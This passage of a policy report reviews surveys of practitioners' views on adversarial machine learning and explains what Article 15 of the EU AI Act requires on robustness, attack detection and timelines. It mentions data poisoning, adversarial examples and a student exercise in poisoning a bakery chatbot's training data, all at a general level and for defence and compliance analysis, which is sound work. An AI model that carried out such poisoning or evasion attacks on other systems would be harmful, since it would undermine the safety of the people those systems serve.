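but the formula assumes that the researchers drew people at random from the whole population of practitioners. It doesn't account for differences between people who answer messages about AI surveys and people who ignore them. Only 201 respondents answered every question, which would raise the margin to about 7% even for a random sample.

### Twelve professionals and fifteen students

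Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, offer more recent but much more limited evidence. They surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university message board for students and alumni. They also recruited 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University with posters and a Slack message.

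Five of the 12 professionals (42%) said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in their machine learning projects. This figure isn't comparable with the 3.6% in the survey of 139 practitioners, because a vulnerability is only a weakness that somebody could exploit. Eight of the professionals had worked with neural networks. When asked which type of attack on neural networks was most plausible, five chose poisoning and two chose altered inputs.

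Most of the 12 professionals expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance. The paper gives the share as 68%, which is impossible with 12 people and presumably means eight. Their worry is reasonable, since the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's analysis is less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary one.

The professionals considered availability less important than confidentiality and protection from tampering, and most were relatively unconcerned about attacks that shut down a service. Those priorities may make sense for a company that mainly worries about leaked customer data, but they would be bad for a hospital or a driverless taxi company, where an attacker can do harm just by making a detector reject legitimate inputs.

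Kakkad and colleagues also report that professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. But they ran six statistical tests on 12 people, and a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008. Only one of the six results meets that threshold, and it concerns a background in privacy, not security.

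The students attempted two security puzzles, including one that involved poisoning the training data of a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. Nine of the 15 had previously learnt about attacks on websites from such puzzles, but only one had learnt about attacks on machine learning, which suggests a gap in training. However, the students and the professionals answered different questions, so the paper can't establish how the views of industry and academia differ.

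### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, and applies only to high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). High risk includes more than physical danger. According to the Commission's *AI Act* page, it covers software that scores exams or sorts job applications, as well as safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery.

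*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that unexpected changes in a network's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

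Paragraph 5, the one that mentions detection, calls for "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks". The threats it lists include poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. But providers have to include these measures only "where appropriate". The Commission's summary above the legal text leaves out this condition and the word "detect", though the Commission warns that summaries aren't legally binding.

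| Part of Article 15 | Does it demand a detector? | Does it set a performance level? |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1: appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No | No figure, only an "appropriate" level |
| Paragraph 3: accuracy in the instructions for use | No | No, but the provider must declare its own figures |
| Paragraph 4: resilience to errors and faults | No, though it suggests backup or fail-safe plans | No |
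| Paragraph 5: resilience to attacks | Only where appropriate, and it doesn't specify what kind | No |

A provider could probably meet the requirement to detect attacks with a component that rejects suspicious inputs, which is the most obvious method, with a log that reveals a suspicious series of queries, or with a search for triggers before anyone uses the network. The text doesn't require the system to spot every malicious input before acting on it.

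In practice, Article 15 mostly requires a provider to explain which attacks are relevant to its system, why its defences suit the risk, and why it left others out. In their survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues call the words "where appropriate" crucial, because outsiders' access varies greatly between systems. A model that nobody outside a factory can reach may not need the same protection as a public online service. A provider could also use these words as an excuse to do very little, if it can persuade an assessor that attacks are unlikely.

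Article 15 doesn't mention false alarms either. It requires a provider to declare the system's accuracy, but doesn't expressly require a detection rate, a false alarm rate or the accuracy under attack. This could discourage providers from adding defences that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because customers will see the lower figure in the instructions but may never see how much protection they gained.

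The law's suggestion of backup or fail-safe plans is arguably more useful for high-risk systems than its mention of detection, because a good fallback can help with fog, a broken sensor or an attack. But the law lists these plans only as one possible route to robustness, and doesn't require anyone to show that the fallback is safer than the network's own answer.

### Which systems, and from when

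These requirements were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The new dates, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) confirms in an update from October 2026, are:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as safety components in critical infrastructure
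- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices

The second date doesn't straightforwardly apply to every product. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, links that date to the product laws in section A of Annex I. Aviation and road vehicles are in section B, and the Act affects them mainly by amending the laws that already govern them.

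*Article 108*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out changes to the EU's civil aviation regulation. They require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. The 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. It leaves the existing aviation authorities and approval procedures in place, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide. The maker of a runway-finding network would therefore deal with aviation regulators, and what it must do about attacks will depend on the rules they apply.

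The definition of a safety component also matters for detectors, and the Commission published draft guidelines on it in May 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, an AI system counts as a safety component if its purpose is to perform a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. One example is lane assistance in a car.

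A malicious-input detector that uses machine learning could meet both criteria, because its purpose is safety and a false alarm that makes a car brake suddenly could injure someone. If it does, a manufacturer that adds a detector to a medical device or a car must justify the accuracy and attack resistance of a second AI component. The draft doesn't discuss detectors, so this is only an inference from the definition.

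Mondaq also notes that a manufacturer can't avoid high-risk classification by choosing to check its own compliance when product law allows self-assessment. The classification depends on what the system does and what happens if it fails.

### Standards that don't exist yet

When a law requires an "appropriate" level of protection, more detailed guidance is needed to explain what that means. In the EU, technical documents called harmonised standards set out how to comply. A provider that follows one is presumed to have met the corresponding legal requirement.

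In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write harmonised standards for high-risk AI. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

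A company that builds a scan reader today therefore has to guess what evidence an assessor will accept in 2028. It could test its system against adaptive attacks, as researchers recommend, and report detection and false alarm rates together. But no harmonised standard yet specifies how strong the attacks should be or which results are good enough. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, which could fill some of this gap. But benchmarks built around standard attacks would be of limited use, because detectors that score well on those attacks have often failed against adaptive ones.

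### Current practice and the new requirements

The attacks that Article 15 lists are broadly the ones that worried practitioners in 2020. Poisoning, which Siva Kumar and colleagues' respondents chose most often, comes first in paragraph 5. The paragraph also covers pre-trained components, so it is relevant to the 48% of practitioners in the 2023 survey who build on other people's models. They can't assume, as some analysts in the 2020 interviews did, that a well-known supplier has dealt with the problem.

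Most organisations in the 2020 interviews would have struggled to meet the new requirements, since only three of the 25 that answered said they secured their machine learning systems. The law also mentions responding to attacks. To do this, an organisation needs records of what the system did and people who can interpret them. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security staff could not see how machine learning systems were operating. The researchers recommended recording important events in a form that existing security software can read, and writing detection rules that analysts at different organisations can share.

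It is hard to say how much has changed, because none of the later surveys included the same question. The 2023 survey found no significant link between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and how much access they gave outsiders. Grosse and colleagues infer that security isn't the main influence on these choices, and that regulation is needed to make AI systems more secure. Their data are compatible with that, but the lack of a significant link in a sample of volunteers is fairly weak evidence.

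Many organisations can't currently tell whether an odd failure was an accident or an attack, as with the two autonomous vehicles in the 2022 survey. If providers respond to Article 15 by keeping better records, the number of known attacks could rise even if the actual number stays the same.
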